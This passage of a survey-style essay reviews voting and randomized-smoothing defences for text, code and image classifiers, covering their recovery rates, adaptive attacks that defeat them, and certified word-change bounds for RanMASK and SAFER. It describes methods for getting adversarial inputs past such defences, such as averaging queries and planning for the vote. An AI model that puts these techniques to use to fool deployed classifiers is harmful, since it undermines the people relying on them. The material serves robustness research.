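Wang and colleagues compared their vote with two defences that try to correct the text. DISP uses one trained model to find suspicious words and another to predict what they should be. FGWS replaces each rare word with its most frequent synonym. Averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and classifier, accuracy under attack was 29 percent without a defence, 64 percent with DISP, 74 percent with FGWS and 81 percent with the vote.

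FGWS thus achieved about six-sevenths of the vote's improvement with a fixed rule and no random variants. This supports the idea that attackers' synonyms fool classifiers because they are rare. The vote's advantage was largest for the convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers (63 percent against 46) and smallest for BERT and RoBERTa on news and Yahoo! Answers (3 to 6 points).

ATINTER, the trained rewriter of Gupta and colleagues, also works without a vote. It lowers clean accuracy by about half a point, while Wang and colleagues' vote lowers it by 0.1 points on average and at most 0.9. No experiment has compared the two directly, so we can't tell from these figures which recovers more labels. Unlike ATINTER, the vote needs no examples of attacks, but it needs a good list of synonyms and 25 runs of the classifier for every text. The prompts in *Reformulation is All You Need* don't need such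 examples either, so a defender now has to justify using a vote instead of a single rewrite by a general language model. None of the voting experiments on text described here includes that comparison.

### Testing one word at a time

Random replacement may change many words the attacker left alone and miss the ones the attacker changed. VoteTRANS, a detector by Nguyen-Son and colleagues, tests words one at a time. It replaces a word with each of its possible synonyms, keeps the rest of the text unchanged, and takes a vote over the labels the classifier gives these copies. If the vote for any word differs from the classifier's label for the received text, or is a tie that includes that label, VoteTRANS flags the text as adversarial and stops.

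This works best when undoing one replacement is enough, and many attacks change only one word. In *CHECKHARD*, Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues (2022) counted the words PWWS changed to fool a convolutional network. PWWS changed only one word in 50 percent of the adversarial texts from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that average about nine words, and in 36 percent of those from IMDB.

Across 14 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack, VoteTRANS caught an average of 96 percent of adversarial texts. Nguyen-Son and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate, but their other scores imply that VoteTRANS flagged about 10 percent of ordinary texts. It did worse on short texts, catching 88 percent of one-sentence film reviews attacked with PWWS and flagging about 22 percent of the ordinary ones.

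Checking every word makes the detector sensitive, but it also creates many chances for a false alarm on an ordinary text. If each word of a 40-word story had only a 0.25 percent chance of losing its vote, and the votes were independent, the detector would flag almost 10 percent of such stories. The detector was less reliable on adversarial news texts that the classifier labelled with at least 90 percent confidence. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 79 percent on those texts, while its overall scores on news were mostly around 95 percent. These texts probably lie further past the decision boundary, so replacing one word is less likely to bring them back across it.

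VoteTRANS only detects attacks. The earlier system CheckHARD uses a similar test and also supplies a new label. For each word, it measures the share of variants whose label changes. If that share exceeds a threshold for any word, the system takes a vote among the variants whose label changed, which excludes the label given to the received text. Both datasets in the experiments have only two labels, so the vote always picks the other one. The results therefore measure how well the threshold test works and provide little evidence about recovery with four or ten labels.

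Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested CheckHARD against ten attacks on a convolutional network that classified SST-2 sentences. The attacks reduced the network's accuracy to 1 to 48 percent. With CheckHARD's corrections, accuracy was 79 to 96 percent, compared with 41 to 66 percent for FGWS. When used to detect attacks, CheckHARD flagged 68 to 92 percent of the adversarial sentences and wrongly flagged 9 to 16 percent of the originals.

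Unlike FGWS, CheckHARD also used RoBERTa to label each variant and pooled its votes with those of the network under attack. The attacker had targeted only the network, so RoBERTa would usually still predict the true label. Against PWWS, CheckHARD reached 96 percent accuracy with RoBERTa's votes and 82 percent without them. The 82 percent is still well above the 66 percent for FGWS, but it assumes that the defender draws synonyms from the same source as the attacker. When the defender's changes came from a different attack, accuracy without RoBERTa's votes was between 67 and 78 percent.

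A defender who has RoBERTa might do better to use it as the classifier. On unattacked SST-2 sentences, RoBERTa alone is right 95 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the smaller network with CheckHARD and RoBERTa's votes. Nguyen-Son and colleagues do not report how accurately RoBERTa alone labels the adversarial sentences aimed at the smaller network, a figure that would show how much the vote contributes.

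Testing every word also takes far more computation than testing a fixed set of 25 variants. When it also used RoBERTa, VoteTRANS averaged 216 classifier runs per news text and 1,151 per IMDB review. Most of the computation goes to ordinary texts, because the detector stops early only if it finds something suspicious. An adversarial IMDB review took 0.4 seconds and an ordinary one took 17.5 seconds.

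When VoteTRANS checked only the 5 percent of words that most influenced the classifier, its average time per IMDB review fell to about half a second, and it still caught 92 percent of the adversarial reviews.

### Voting over altered program code

In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models for Intelligent Code Understanding*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) test an ungated vote as a defense for classifiers that read source code rather than prose. The tasks include deciding whether a function contains a defect and finding duplicated code, known as clone detection. An attacker can often change the label by renaming a few variables, which doesn't change what the program does.

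ENBECOME makes 100 variants of each program. For each variant, it randomly picks 90 percent of the names and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in them, making the same change wherever a name occurs. The classifier labels all the variants, and the system returns the most common label.

They tested it on CodeBERT, a BERT-like model for program code, against three attacks. The figures below show the percentage of attacked programs that the classifier mislabelled.

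| Attack | Defects: no defence | Defects: vote | Clones: no defence | Clones: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 36.1% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| ALERT | 46.8% | 8.7% | 17.7% | 1.4% |
| CODA | 44.4% | 11.7% | 38.1% | 1.7% |
| Average | 42.4% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 1.3% |

On these averages, the vote undid at least 77 percent of the successful attacks on defect detection and 94 percent of those on clone detection. In defect detection, two defences that retrain the classifier left 22 and 27 percent of the attacked programs mislabelled. The vote also did well against CODA, which changes a program's structure as well as its names, even though the variants change only the names.

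Clean accuracy barely changed. It rose from 61.9 to 62.2 percent in defect detection, although the paper's abstract calls this a drop, and stayed at 96.7 percent in clone detection. Using 1,000 variants instead of 100 did not improve the results, which suggests that most programs already had a clear majority for one label.

The vote took 0.7 seconds per program for defect detection and 1.5 seconds for clone detection, while the retrained classifiers took less than 0.02 seconds. But the vote saved up to about 95 hours of retraining.

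These results show that voting can still compete with newer defences, but they are a poor guide to how well it would work on film reviews. A variable's name doesn't affect whether a program contains a defect, so the defender can scramble nine in ten names without changing the true label. In a review, the choice of adjective often determines the label. The classifier is also an older type, and in defect detection it mislabels 38 percent of unattacked programs.

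### What happens to ordinary texts

For a service that is rarely attacked, the effect on ordinary texts may matter more than the recovery rate. Dong and colleagues are not very concerned about false alarms, because their vote gave the correct label to more than four in five wrongly flagged news texts. They recommend a low threshold for the gate.

The remaining errors affect many texts because the gate flags so many. For TextCNN, it appears to flag 21 to 28 percent of ordinary news texts, and 19 percent of those lack the correct label after the vote, which is 4 to 5 percent of all ordinary news texts. The figure is about 3 percent for the LSTM. Some of these texts may have had the wrong label before the vote, in which case the true loss in accuracy is smaller. Dong and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for the complete system.

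Suppose the classifier had labelled all of them correctly. With TextCNN and back-translation, the system recovers about 70 percent of adversarial news texts, so attacks would have to make up roughly 5 to 7 percent of all texts before it recovered more labels than it spoiled. Wang and colleagues' vote has a much lower break-even point. In one of its worst cases, the convolutional network on IMDB, it lowers clean accuracy by 0.9 points and raises accuracy under attack by about 75 points, so it recovers more labels than it spoils once attacks exceed about 1.2 percent of texts.

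A vote may also correct ordinary texts that the classifier misclassifies. Many of these lie near a decision boundary, as adversarial texts do, and CheckHARD deliberately treats the two alike. The table gives clean accuracy before and after CheckHARD's corrections. RoBERTa helped to label the variants, except when it was the protected classifier, in which case a similar model, XLNet, replaced it.

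| Classifier | SST-2: before | SST-2: after | IMDB: before | IMDB: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 81.9% | 88.3% | 86.1% | 90.3% |
| LSTM | 83.5% | 88.1% | 87.9% | 90.9% |
| BERT | 93.3% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| RoBERTa | 95.3% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 95.3% |

The weaker classifiers gained from a stronger one's votes. But on the short SST-2 sentences, BERT lost 4 points and RoBERTa lost 6, because the system flipped more correct labels than wrong ones. A single bad synonym can reverse the meaning of a nine-word sentence. In an example from the paper, the substitutes for "warm" in "A warm, laughable, charter film" include "cold". IMDB reviews average 236 words, so one bad synonym rarely decides the label.

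Without help from a stronger classifier, a vote corrects few ordinary errors on balance, because a classifier that mislabels a question will usually mislabel 25 rewordings of it too. Wang and colleagues' largest gain in clean accuracy was 1.3 points, for RoBERTa on Yahoo! Answers. On the same questions, the convolutional network mislabelled 30.5 percent without the vote and 30.7 percent with it.

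## Attackers who anticipate the vote

Most of the recovery rates so far come from static attacks, in which the attacker doesn't design the text to withstand alteration. An attacker who expects the vote can search for a text whose perturbed copies also get the wrong label. A static test includes such texts only by accident, so it can make the vote look much stronger than it is.

### The vote has its own decision boundary

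A vote over random variants seems unpredictable, but the unpredictability shrinks as the number of variants grows. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which deals with image classifiers, describes a randomised defence by its average output,

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(T(x))\right]$$

where $T(x)$ is a random variant of the input $x$ and $f$ gives the classifier's scores. Each variant is random, but the average over all possible variants is fixed. The defended system therefore has a decision boundary of its own, and an attacker can search for a text on the wrong side of it.

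Suppose that the invented text from earlier, which has a margin of −0.2, originally had a margin of 1.0 and that each of the attacker's three replacements lowered it by 0.4. The defender redraws each attacked word with a probability of 0.6, and a redraw restores the full 0.4. On average, each replacement lowers the variants' margin by $0.4 - 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, which is why three replacements left the mean margin at +0.52. At this rate, the attacker needs seven replacements to make the mean negative.

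The attacker may not need more words, though, if nearly all the synonyms of some words are misleading. If a redraw restored only 0.1, each replacement would lower the variants' margin by 0.34, and three replacements would be just enough.

The randomness makes this search harder because the attacker sees only an estimate of $F(x)$. If the variants' margins have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the defender averages 25 of them, the result varies from query to query with a standard deviation of $0.4/\sqrt{25} = 0.08$. When the attacker compares two texts, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.11, which can easily hide the effect of a useful replacement. Averaging 16 queries for each text reduces it to about 0.03. The attacker can therefore overcome the noise by making more queries, but detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many.

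Noise can also make an attack look more effective than it is. A search that stops the first time the vote is wrong may have stopped on an unlucky draw of perturbed copies, and a fresh vote on the same text may return the true label. *Stochastic Security* therefore recommends averaging over enough variants to approximate $F(x)$ before counting an attack as successful.

### Images that survive random changes

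In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) designed an attack called OptMargin against Cao and Gong's vote over noisy images. The real vote has no usable gradient, so they replaced it with a small stand-in made of 20 copies of the image, 19 of them shifted in different random directions. The attack searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel all 20. They kept the same 19 shifts throughout the search, then tested the finished images against a vote over 100 new random copies.

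The table gives accuracy on 100 images from each collection. The size of the change is the root-mean-square difference per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1 for MNIST and 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST: change | MNIST: no vote | MNIST: vote | CIFAR-10: change | CIFAR-10: no vote | CIFAR-10: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99% | 99% | – | 96% | 93% |
| Carlini and Wagner, smallest change | 0.073 | 0% | 95% | 0.82 | 0% | 71% |
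| One large step | 0.219 | 9% | 16% | 8.00 | 17% | 16% |
| OptMargin | 0.158 | 0% | 1% | 1.13 | 0% | 5% |

The vote recovered almost no labels once the attacker planned for it, although a static test with the Carlini and Wagner attack would have suggested that it recovers most of them. Even the one-step attack, which was not designed to counter the vote, largely defeated it, because a single large step usually carries the image well past the decision boundary. Static tests can therefore give very different results depending on where the chosen attack stops.

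He and colleagues also trained classifiers on adversarial images before applying the vote. Accuracy under OptMargin was still only 10 percent on MNIST and 5 percent on CIFAR-10.

Cao and Gong had tried a simpler adaptation, which takes a finished adversarial image and pushes it further in the same direction. It reached 64 percent success on MNIST when the changes to the image were doubled, and 85 percent on CIFAR-10 when they were made 2.8 times as large. Pushing further than that lowered the success rate. The attacks aimed for one particular wrong label, and some images overshot into the region of another.

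That peak is weak evidence of how well the vote resists attackers who would accept any wrong label. Cao and Gong also simulated an attacker who runs several existing attacks, including a version of Carlini and Wagner's that pushes images deeper into the wrong region, and keeps the smallest change that fools the vote. This attacker succeeded on every image in both collections. The changes, measured as straight-line distance, were on average about 17 percent larger than those needed to fool the undefended classifier on MNIST, and about 70 percent larger on CIFAR-10. Cao and Gong rightly emphasise that the vote still forces attackers to make larger changes, but it added very little protection on MNIST.

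### How much protection comes from randomness

Attackers have broken image defences that relied on randomness, although researchers have often credited randomness itself with stopping attacks. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) reviews this history. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke early defences of this kind using expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws before each step of the attack. Later defences used more randomness. BaRT, for example, combined 25 kinds of random transformation and lasted three years before another group broke it.

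Gao and colleagues then repeated published attacks on five randomised defences without the averaging. The original attacks had succeeded 100 percent of the time, and the simplified ones succeeded 96 to 100 percent. Against a defence that randomly rescales images, the simplified attack needed 200 gradient calculations instead of 30,000. An image attack can take hundreds of small steps, so errors caused by the randomness tend to cancel out.

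A greedy attack on text lacks this advantage. It makes a few large changes and never revisits them, so a word picked because of a noisy score stays in the text. Ordinary text attacks may therefore do poorly against random variants even when a more thorough attack would succeed.

Standard attacks can also underperform against image classifiers when the defense uses enough randomness. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tested AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, on classifiers protected by random transformations. AutoAttack did worse than a basic attack that averages over the transformations. An evaluation that relied on AutoAttack would have overstated the protection.

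Gao and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which voting removes the benefit of randomness. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 for one label and −1 for the other, and the classifier uses only its sign. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold to account for this mean, and a majority vote averages out the rest of the noise. The table applies their formulas to an attacker who can move an input by 0.5, with all standard deviations set to 1.

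| System | Labelled correctly before the attack | Of those, still correct under attack | Correct before and under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Noise | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| Noise and retraining | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Noise, retraining and a large vote | 84% | 82% | 69% |

The middle column is Gao and colleagues' measure of robustness. By that measure, noise helps and the vote removes that benefit. But over all inputs in this example, the noise only did harm, and the vote undid that harm.

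The model assumes a flat boundary and symmetric noise, so it doesn't cover a curved boundary or a generator that moves the variants towards the true label. It does show that voting counteracts randomness, because the purpose of a vote is to make the output less random.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that randomness can help an attacker who may submit the same input repeatedly. If a random system labels a text correctly with probability $p$ each time, it gets all of $N$ independent attempts right with probability $p^N$. If 70 percent of a text's possible variants would get the true label, one vote over 25 variants is correct about 98 percent of the time, but 100 such votes are all correct only about 17 percent of the time. If the share is 55 percent, even ten votes are all correct only 3 percent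 of the time.

A defender can prevent this by using the same random choices every time. Lucas and colleagues tested this with a vote over noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images. The fixed vote resisted a gradient attack about as well as the random version, provided it pooled at least five or so copies. They conclude that the protection comes from pooling nearby copies, not from unpredictability. Fixing the random choices could weaken a text defense, however, because it also removes the noise that confuses a greedy search. The attacker can also still submit a different rewording.

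### Letting the attacker query a text vote

Wang and colleagues tested their synonym vote against attackers who could query the defended system during the search. They ran the same five attacks as in the static test, using the convolutional network and AG's News. The table compares accuracy in the two tests for the vote and for FGWS, the defence that replaces rare words with common synonyms.

| Attack | Vote: static | Vote: informed | FGWS: static | FGWS: informed |
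|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 84.1% | 83.3% | 76.2% | 48.3% |
| PWWS | 85.1% | 81.4% | 75.8% | 45.4% |
| Particle swarm | 86.8% | 84.8% | 76.2% | 42.7% |
| TextFooler | 86.0% | 85.0% | 77.5% | 50.7% |
| Labels only | 88.1% | 89.4% | 80.0% | 50.9% |

The vote lost about 1 point on average, while FGWS lost about 30. Wang and colleagues suggest that attackers got around FGWS by choosing common words as replacements. They think the vote held up because its uncertainty makes it hard for the attacker's search to find good replacements.

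That explanation is plausible, but it weakens the result. If the attacks failed because the scores were noisy, an attacker who averaged repeated queries might have done much better. Wang and colleagues do not describe any such averaging. The label-only attack also did 1.3 points worse with access to the vote than without it. The difference may be chance, but it suggests that the attacks coped badly with the vote. Access should normally help an attacker, who could always have submitted the static texts.

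*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a check for this problem. The tester fixes the defence's random choices and confirms that the attack succeeds, then gradually restores the randomness and watches the success rate fall. If the attack fails even with fixed choices, it is probably faulty. For a text vote, fixing the choices would mean keeping the same replacement rules throughout a search. Wang and colleagues' informed test doesn't include this step, so it cannot separate the benefit of pooling variants from the difficulty of searching through noise.

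TextFooler did far better in Li, Xu and colleagues' experiment. It cut the accuracy of SAFER, a similar vote, to 32 percent when SAFER added up scores as Wang and colleagues' vote does. The two results are hard to reconcile. One used BERT and the other a convolutional network. The attacks probably also had different limits, since TextFooler left undefended BERT with 61 percent accuracy on news in Wang and colleagues' static test but 19 percent in Li, Xu and colleagues' experiment.

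The 81 to 89 percent that Wang and colleagues report shows that five ordinary attacks do not easily get past their vote. It is weak evidence about an attacker who adapts the search to the vote.

### An attack on the gate

Dong and colleagues tested their gate, which compares two classifiers, against an attacker who knows about it. They altered TextBugger to choose words whose replacement kept lowering the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifiers. They ran it on 1,000 ordinary texts from each dataset and counted how often it evaded the gate.

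| Classifiers | News | Rotten Tomatoes | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, no gate (average) | 64% | 77% | 86% |
| TextCNN and LSTM | 1.6% | 28.4% | 6.5% |
| TextCNN and BiLSTM | 0.8% | 24.4% | 10.7% |
| LSTM and BiLSTM | 2.8% | 24.3% | 43.8% |
| Two, average | 1.7% | 25.7% | 20.3% |
| All three | 0.2% | 12.4% | 0% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the gate is resilient. The averages don't show a large difference on IMDB, where the attack evaded the pair of recurrent networks about four to seven times as often as it evaded either pair that included TextCNN. Similar networks presumably make similar mistakes, so a second classifier helps most when its design is different. Adding a third classifier reduced evasion further, but it also gives ordinary texts more chances to trigger a false alarm.

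The attack was probably too weak to support the paper's conclusion. In the paper's static tests on news, ordinary TextBugger fooled TextCNN on 165 of 300 texts, and the gate missed about 7 percent of those, so about 4 percent of the original texts got a wrong label and no alarm. The figure for the LSTM is also about 4 percent. The altered attack reached only 1.6 percent against the same pair of classifiers. On IMDB it did about as well as the static attack, at 6.5 percent against an inferred 6 to 8 percent. Knowing about the gate clearly helped only on Rotten Tomatoes, where evasion rose to 28 percent from an inferred 16 to 18 percent.

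The attack's goal may explain this. An ordinary text already has a low divergence, because both classifiers usually give it the true label with similar confidence. The attacker needs them to agree on a wrong label, and lowering the divergence does not help with that. Dong and colleagues do not describe any balancing of the two aims.

Their test also covers only the gate and counts every flagged text as a failed attack. In the static experiments, back-translation and voting recovered the true label for only about 84 percent of flagged TextBugger texts. An attacker could therefore succeed even with a flagged text, if its variants keep the wrong label. The experiment did not test this, so its low percentages are not failure rates for the complete system.

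### Whether text limits the attacker

Defenders can reply that attacks on images exaggerate the danger. An attacker can adjust thousands of pixels by any amount, whereas a sentence has a limited number of words, each with only a few acceptable replacements. Within those limits, there might be no text whose perturbed copies all get the wrong label.

This argument is reasonable, but experiments on text only partly support it. TextFooler found enough replacements to reduce SAFER's accuracy to 32 percent, and attacks on FGWS found enough even though that defence undoes replacements with rare words. These attacks used generous lists of candidates. Chiang and Lee found that few of the usual candidates are true synonyms in context, so an attacker who had to preserve the meaning would have far fewer replacements to choose from. The protection would then come mostly from the strict requirement to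 preserve meaning. A defender cannot impose that requirement on an attacker, and only readers who notice the change can enforce it.

A second argument for voting is that stronger attacks must change the input more, which makes them easier to notice. In image experiments, stronger attacks did make larger changes, but the size of the increase varied. OptMargin's changes were about twice as large as the smallest ones on MNIST, where He and colleagues say that people could see the changes but still easily recognise the digit. On CIFAR-10 they were only 37 percent larger. Cao and Gong's stronger attacks made some digits unrecognisable. Those images were no longer properly adversarial, so the true success rates were lower than the published ones.

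Neither Wang and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues report how many more words their informed attacks changed. Text length probably matters a great deal. Seven replacements instead of three, as in the invented example, would change most of a nine-word film review but only about 3 percent of a typical IMDB review. Hauser and colleagues observed that readers often overlook scattered replacements in long texts, so this argument is stronger for short texts than for long ones.

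Software may detect adversarial images that people miss. Warren He and colleagues measured how far they could move an image in about a thousand or more random directions before its label changed, and trained a second classifier on these distances. It distinguished images made by the OptMargin attack from ordinary ones with 90.4 percent accuracy, which a vote over nearby copies could not do. They caution that a better attack might also imitate the surroundings of an ordinary image. The check also requires many more runs of the original classifier than the vote does.

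The argument that voting makes attacks require more computation has firmer support. Gao, presenting the work on random defences, accepts that they still make black-box attacks harder. TextFooler averaged 166 queries on a short film review. Against a vote over 25 variants, that many queries would take 4,150 runs of the classifier, or 66,400 if the attacker averaged 16 answers per query. Back-translation slows the search further. At Dong and colleagues' average of 122 seconds per text, 166 queries in succession would take more than five and a half hours.

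But when the attacker queries an online service, the service does the computing for those runs. The runs hinder the attacker only if the service limits queries, and an attacker with a copy of the classifier can avoid the limit by searching offline. The attacker may also need fewer copies than the defender. OptMargin used 20 copies of each image to defeat a vote among 100, and its slowest searches took about eight minutes per image on a single graphics card.

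## What can be proved about a vote

A recovery rate measured under attack depends on which attacks the testers tried, and a better attack may lower it. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the voted label of a particular text, regardless of how the attacker searches or how much they know about the defence.

Certificates for votes come from a technique called randomized smoothing, which treats the vote itself as the classifier. If $f$ is the original classifier and $T(x)$ is a random variant of the text $x$, the smoothed classifier is

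$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; p_c(x), \qquad p_c(x) = P\big(f(T(x)) = c\big)$$

$p_c(x)$ is the vote share that label $c$ would get from infinitely many variants. If an attacker changes a few words, many of the variants stay the same, so the vote shares can shift only by a limited amount. When the leading label's lead is too large for these shifts to overcome, the voted label cannot change. The argument makes no assumptions about how $f$ works, so it applies to classifiers of any size.

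The best-known result concerns images. Cao and Gong proposed their vote over noisy copies without a proof, and two other groups later proved guarantees that were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest guarantee that the vote shares alone can justify. With two labels and normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the voted label stays the same for every change shorter than

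$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $p$ is the winning label's share and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 84 percent of the noisy copies get the same label, $R$ is about 0.5. A change of that length could alter 1,000 pixels by about 4 each on a scale of 0 to 255.

On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, one of their smoothed classifiers labelled 67 percent of ordinary images correctly. For 49 percent of images, they could certify the correct label against every change up to length 0.5. Their best classifier for changes up to length 3 labelled 44 percent of ordinary images correctly and had certificates for 12 percent. A defender cannot add a small amount of noise to a word, so the text versions need other sources of randomness.

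### The masking certificate

The simplest text certificate comes from RanMASK, the masking vote that Li, Xu and colleagues tested against TextFooler. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. Each variant keeps $k$ of the text's $h$ words, chosen at random, and masks the rest. The attacker may replace up to $d$ words with anything, including misspellings, but may not add or remove words.

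To see how far the vote can shift, make the variants of the original and the attacked text in pairs that keep the same positions. If none of the kept positions holds a changed word, the two masked copies are identical and the classifier gives them the same label. The vote shares can therefore differ only because of copies that contain a changed word. The fraction of such copies is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}$$

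The first binomial coefficient counts the ways to keep $k$ unchanged words, and the second counts all the ways to keep $k$ words. In the worst case, all the copies containing a changed word switch from the true label to the same wrong one. The true label still has a share of at least $p - \Delta$, which is a majority whenever $p > \tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta$.

Take a 40-word news story, with four words kept in each variant and two changed by the attacker:

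$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{36 \times 35}{40 \times 39} \approx 0.19$$

If the true label's share of the vote on the original text is above about 69 percent, replacing any two words cannot change the result. The table gives the share required for other numbers of changed words.

| Words changed | Variants containing a changed word | Share needed on the original text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60.0% |
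| 2 | 19.2% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 27.7% | 77.7% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 42.7% | 92.7% |
| 6 | 49.3% | 99.3% |
| 7 | 55.2% | impossible |

This kind of guarantee requires heavy masking. If each variant kept half of the 40 words, any single changed word would appear in half of the variants, so even a unanimous vote would not guarantee the label. Hauser and colleagues tried light masking, which can recover labels but keeps too many words for this guarantee.

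The bound is also pessimistic. Zeng and colleagues say masking works because a variant rarely contains all the changed words, and some of them are often not enough to fool the classifier. *RobustMask* (2025), which extends the masking vote from labelling texts to ranking them, gives the same explanation. In the 40-word example, 19 percent of the variants contain at least one changed word, but only 0.8 percent contain both. An attack that needs both words would therefore reduce the true label's share of the vote by less than one percentage point. The certificate has to allow for a loss of 19 points because it also covers attacks in which either word is enough.

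### Bounding the share from a sample

The 40-word story has 91,390 possible variants, and a longer text has far too many to classify, so the defender must estimate the share from a random sample. That estimate could be too high by chance, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound instead of the observed share.

Zeng and colleagues classify 1,000 masked copies to choose the label and another 5,000 to compute a lower bound on that label's share with 95 percent confidence. If 72 percent of the 5,000 copies get the chosen label, the bound is about 71 percent, which is enough to certify the label against two changed words in the 40-word story. If the defender classifies only 100 copies and 72 get the label, the bound is about 64 percent, which is enough for only one changed word.

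One-sided votes need far fewer copies. If 50 copies all agree, the lower bound is 94 percent, which is enough to certify the vote against five changed words. With 5,000 unanimous copies, the bound rises to 99.9 percent, which adds only a sixth word. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) derive general formulas for this trade-off and conclude that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual are enough, with minimal loss.

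The certificate covers only the vote over unlimited variants, so a small vote on the attacked text can be unreliable even if many variants of the original text were classified. If the true label's share is 72 percent on the original text and the attacker achieves the full 19-point reduction, the share falls to about 53 percent. A vote over 25 variants would then return the true label only about 61 percent of the time.

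### How many words RanMASK certifies

Zeng and colleagues report certificates for a RoBERTa classifier on AG's News that cover changes to any five words in more than half of the test stories, with 90 percent of the words masked. Clean accuracy with the vote was 91.1 percent. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the certificates covered changes to any two words, and clean accuracy was 81 to 83 percent at the masking rates that achieved this. Two features of the calculation make these figures too optimistic.

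The published procedure increases $d$ by one for as long as the certificate holds, then returns the first value at which it fails, which is one more than the number of words it has certified. This explains an otherwise impossible figure, a median of one certified word on AG's News with only 40 percent of the words masked. At that rate, a changed word appears in about 60 percent of the variants, so no vote share would be high enough to certify even one word. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) reran RanMASK and certified exactly one word fewer at each of the three masking rates that both groups tried.

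| Words masked | Clean accuracy, Zeng and colleagues | Median words certified, Zeng and colleagues | Median words certified, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 4 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 4 |

The other problem is a shortcut in the bound. If a copy of the original text already has a wrong label, changing its words can't take a vote from the true label. Zeng and colleagues therefore multiply $\Delta$ by $\beta$, the true label's share among the original text's copies that keep a word the attacker will change. That step is sound, but $\beta$ depends on which words the attacker chooses, so in practice they replace it with the true label's share among all copies. This lowers the requirement in the 40-word example from 69 to 62 percent.

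This can certify a text that an attacker could break. Suppose the true label has 65 percent of the votes, and every copy that keeps either of two key topic words gets that label. These are 19 percent of all copies. Replacing the two words could change the label of every one of them, leaving the true label with 46 percent. An attacker who ranks words by influence would probably try those two first. Setting $\beta$ to 1, as in the table for the 40-word story, is the safe choice.

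The four-word limit is less than half the number of words TextFooler typically changed in Chiang and Lee's news texts, so many of the texts it altered would fall outside the guarantee. The vote may still recover their labels, but without a guarantee.

### Limiting the attacker to listed synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies against any number of replaced words if the attacker takes every replacement from a known list of synonyms. The defender replaces every word with a random member of that word's replacement set, which contains the word itself and up to 100 related words.

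If "film" and "movie" have the same replacement set, the defender draws from exactly the same variants whichever of the two words the attacker wrote, and the substitution has no effect on the vote. If the sets overlap only partly, the attacker gains a little. Let $q_i$ be the fraction of word $i$'s replacement set that it shares with the set of its worst listed synonym. Replacing several words can change any label's share by at most

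$$1 - \prod_i q_i$$

The product covers the replaced words. With three replaced words and an overlap of 95 percent for each, the limit is 14 points, so with two labels the true label needs a share above about 64 percent. Words with identical sets have $q_i = 1$, so replacing one with another does not raise the limit. SAFER creates many such words by following chains of synonyms and giving every word in a chain the same set if the chain has at most 100 words.

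Ye and colleagues allowed the attacker to replace every word in the text. They classified 5,000 variants of each text and used a 1 percent significance level. Certified accuracy is the fraction of test texts that the vote labels correctly and that have a certificate for the stated limit. On 1,250 IMDB film reviews, certified accuracy was 87.4 percent for BERT and 81.2 percent for a convolutional network, whose clean accuracy was 88.1 percent. The best earlier method, which tracked the range of possible values through each layer of the network, reached 79.7 percent and did not work with BERT.

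On Amazon product reviews, which have five labels, certified accuracy was 24.9 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for the best earlier method. About three in four reviews still had no guarantee.

With the convolutional network on IMDB, replacement sets of up to 20 words gave a clean accuracy of 88.5 percent but a certified accuracy of only 65.6 percent, because the replacement sets of synonymous words overlapped less. Sets of up to 1,000 words nearly closed this gap but lowered clean accuracy to 67.5 percent, presumably because many of the replacements no longer meant the same thing.

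Zeng and colleagues object that a defender cannot choose the attacker's synonym list. With vote counting on news texts, SAFER was 15 points less accurate against BERT-Attack than against TextFooler, whose synonym list it shared, even though BERT-Attack was the weaker attack against undefended BERT. More recent work still uses similar words as the source of randomness. For example, *CluCERT* (2025) aims to certify large language models by masking random words and filling the gaps with words of similar meaning.

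The bounds for synonyms and for masking have the same structure, since both measure how many of the attacked text's variants could also have come from the original. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), which masks each token independently instead of a fixed number, notes that SAFER's bound closely resembles its own. If the defender masks each word with probability 0.9, two changed words are both masked in 81 percent of the variants, almost the same as when the defender leaves exactly four of 40 words unmasked.

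### Allowing insertions and deletions

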